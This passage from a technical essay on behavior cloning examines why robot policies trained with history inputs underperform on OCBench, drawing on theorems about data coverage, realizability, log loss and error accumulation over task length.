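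This is a milder case than the hidden road in the blurred-camera example, because the plan affects the outcome only through the arm's movements, and the block ends up in the right place whichever plan the arm follows. One version of Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim's highway example is imitable for the same reason.

In principle, even a policy without memory could succeed as often as the demonstrator. Suppose its inputs are the current state and the time, and it takes each action exactly as often as the demonstrator does in that state at that time, averaged over all plans. Both start in the same states equally often. In the simulator, the next state depends only on the current state and action, so both also reach the same next states equally often, and the same holds at every later step. The policy might switch plans halfway through, but it would still finish the task as often as the demonstrator.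 The hidden plan therefore can't cause the failure unless the policy also fits the demonstrations imperfectly.

The plan does seem to matter in practice. When Park and Levine changed the program to draw a new plan at every step, policies that predicted one action at a time still did worse than those that predicted 25, but by a smaller margin. They therefore conclude that hidden plans and accumulating errors may both contribute.

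None of this explains why a history would hurt performance. A history reveals part of the demonstrator's plan, which should make the demonstrator easier to imitate, and the lower prediction error suggests that it did. A policy may mistake its own past movements for evidence of a plan, as in the slot-machine example of Ortega and colleagues. But only one arm was good in that example, and any plan works here, so the policy should succeed by continuing the plan its movements suggest, as long as they resemble a plan the demonstrator might have had.

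### Paths that stay narrow

Even unlimited data doesn't meet that last condition. Park and Levine designed the program to move along narrow, smooth paths because they believe human demonstrators do. Older benchmarks often add random noise to the demonstrator's actions, which spreads the recordings over more states. On OCBench, the program occasionally makes a mistake and recovers, but it doesn't drift slightly off course at every step as a learned policy does. A slightly shaky movement may pass through positions that each appear in the recordings, but in a sequence unlike any demonstrated path.

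New episodes fill in the narrow region around the demonstrated paths without widening it. Full support, the condition that every possible state occurs in the recordings, therefore fails. It fails more badly when the policy takes a history as input, because each sequence of 25 states then counts as one input. The critics' Goldilocks regime does not apply either, because it requires a bounded density ratio between the policy and the demonstrator, and that ratio has no upper limit when the policy produces histories the demonstrator never would.

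More varied data could help even where more data of the same kind does not. Torne, Pertsch and colleagues found that adding memory did not harm their large robot model, and they credited the variety of its training data. But in the mug task of Sobol Mark and colleagues, extra demonstrations at first made the plain-history policy worse, before it caught up. They suggest that the first extra demonstrations introduced more kinds of behavior than the policy could learn from at that point.

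OCBench would allow a direct test because its program can already produce a plan from any state. The program could label the states a history-conditioned policy reaches, as the expert does in DAgger. If those labels removed the harm, narrow coverage would be the likely cause; otherwise, the network's limits would be a better explanation. Researchers could also increase the benchmark's setting for how widely the demonstrations spread, leaving everything else unchanged. Park and Levine report neither test for history-conditioned policies.

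### When theory says data is enough

The most optimistic theorem comes from Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* It assumes that the problem is realizable, meaning that the policies available to the learner include the expert's own. Training has to use the log loss, which rewards a policy for giving high probability to the actions the expert took. If the expert always takes the same action in the same state, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

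extra cost ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of available policies, and R is the largest total cost of a run. The length of the task appears only through R. For a task scored as success or failure, R is 1 however long the task lasts, and the quadratic growth in Ross and colleagues' bound disappears.

The proof measures error over whole runs instead of single steps. If a policy would disagree with the expert at some point in a fraction ρ of the expert's runs, its extra cost is at most Rρ. In the brake-light example, the rule "brake when the light is on" is wrong in only 0.33% of frames, but it is wrong at least once in every minute that includes braking, and so in every run that does. A learner that could represent "brake for pedestrians" would need very few demonstrations to tell the two rules apart, because the light rule gives a low probability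 to the first frame of every braking episode.

For a million available policies and δ = 0.05, the bound falls to 0.1 after about 1,400 demonstrations of a success-or-failure task. A neural network can represent far more policies, so the formula doesn't give a practical estimate of how much data is needed. But it implies that the failure should vanish as the data grows, if its assumptions hold.

OCBench's demonstrator follows a plan hidden from the policy, so its actions look random. Foster and colleagues' analysis also covers random demonstrators. The performance gap between the policy and the demonstrator then shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n, but for a success-or-failure task it still approaches zero and doesn't depend on the number of steps. If a history-conditioned policy keeps doing worse with unlimited data, at least one of the theorem's assumptions must be false. The network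 may be unable to represent the demonstrator, or training may not find the best policy it can represent. A half-second history may leave out part of what the demonstrator's next move depends on. Flow matching also minimizes a different error from the log loss in the theorem.

The same paper proves that DAgger can't improve on this guarantee in general when the learner can represent the expert and the policy uses the same network at every step. DAgger can still help on particular tasks. Large gains from it, such as those on Wen and colleagues' simulated robots, are therefore a hint, but not proof, that the learner could not represent the expert.

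### When the network cannot represent the expert

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study what happens without realizability. One of their examples is a policy without memory that copies an expert who uses the whole history. They cite de Haan and colleagues (2019) and Spencer and colleagues as suggesting that errors accumulate because of misspecification, which is closer to the critics' view than to that of de Haan and colleagues.

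They measure how far a policy's runs differ from the expert's by the squared Hellinger distance, a number between 0 for identical distributions of runs and 2 for runs that never coincide. Let ε² be this distance for the best available policy. With unlimited data, one would hope that training finds a policy about that good. Rohatgi and colleagues show that for some sets of policies, training with the log loss instead ends at a distance of roughly

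min(1, Tε²),

up to a constant factor, where T is the number of steps. If the best policy's distance is 0.001 and a task has 700 steps, the trained policy's distance could be around 0.7. More demonstrations don't help, because the learner isn't uncertain about which policy has the lowest loss. The lowest loss belongs to a worse policy.

The log loss can do even worse if a policy gives zero probability to some action. A single demonstration of that action makes the loss infinite, so training rejects the policy however well it behaves otherwise. Rohatgi and colleagues describe a modified loss that avoids this problem, but they prove that no loss that adds up errors step by step, including those used with DAgger, can avoid a factor of T in general. A method that compares whole runs can avoid it but requires an impractical amount of computation.

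The theorem supports the critics' claim that a limited learner can fail with any amount of data, but it is less informative about the brake-light case. The coarse pedestrian rule, which is wrong in a random 1% of frames, gets through a 600-frame minute without an error only 0.2% of the time. By the theorem's measure, it is almost as far from the expert as a policy that never brakes, although a passenger would see a large difference between the two. The rule therefore does not qualify under the theorem as a good policy that training missed.

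### Small errors in continuous movements

A robot arm's actions are continuous, so the theorem from *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, introduced earlier with the drifting van, is also relevant. It shows that if a policy's randomness takes a simple form, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in smooth, stable systems.

Suppose a small deviation grows by 2% at each step once the policy is in control. After 700 steps it is about a million times larger, so an error of a thousandth of a millimeter becomes a meter. If the policy's error shrinks with the square root of the number of demonstrations, reducing the final error tenfold takes a hundred times as much data. The failure would disappear with unlimited data, but an engineer might never collect enough to come close to eliminating it.

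The theorem doesn't apply directly to the policies on OCBench, since flow matching allows complicated randomness and many of the policies predict 25 actions at once. It also doesn't include histories or nuisance variables. But plain cloning avoids the problem when the expert data is spread out, and OCBench's demonstrator is designed to provide the opposite.
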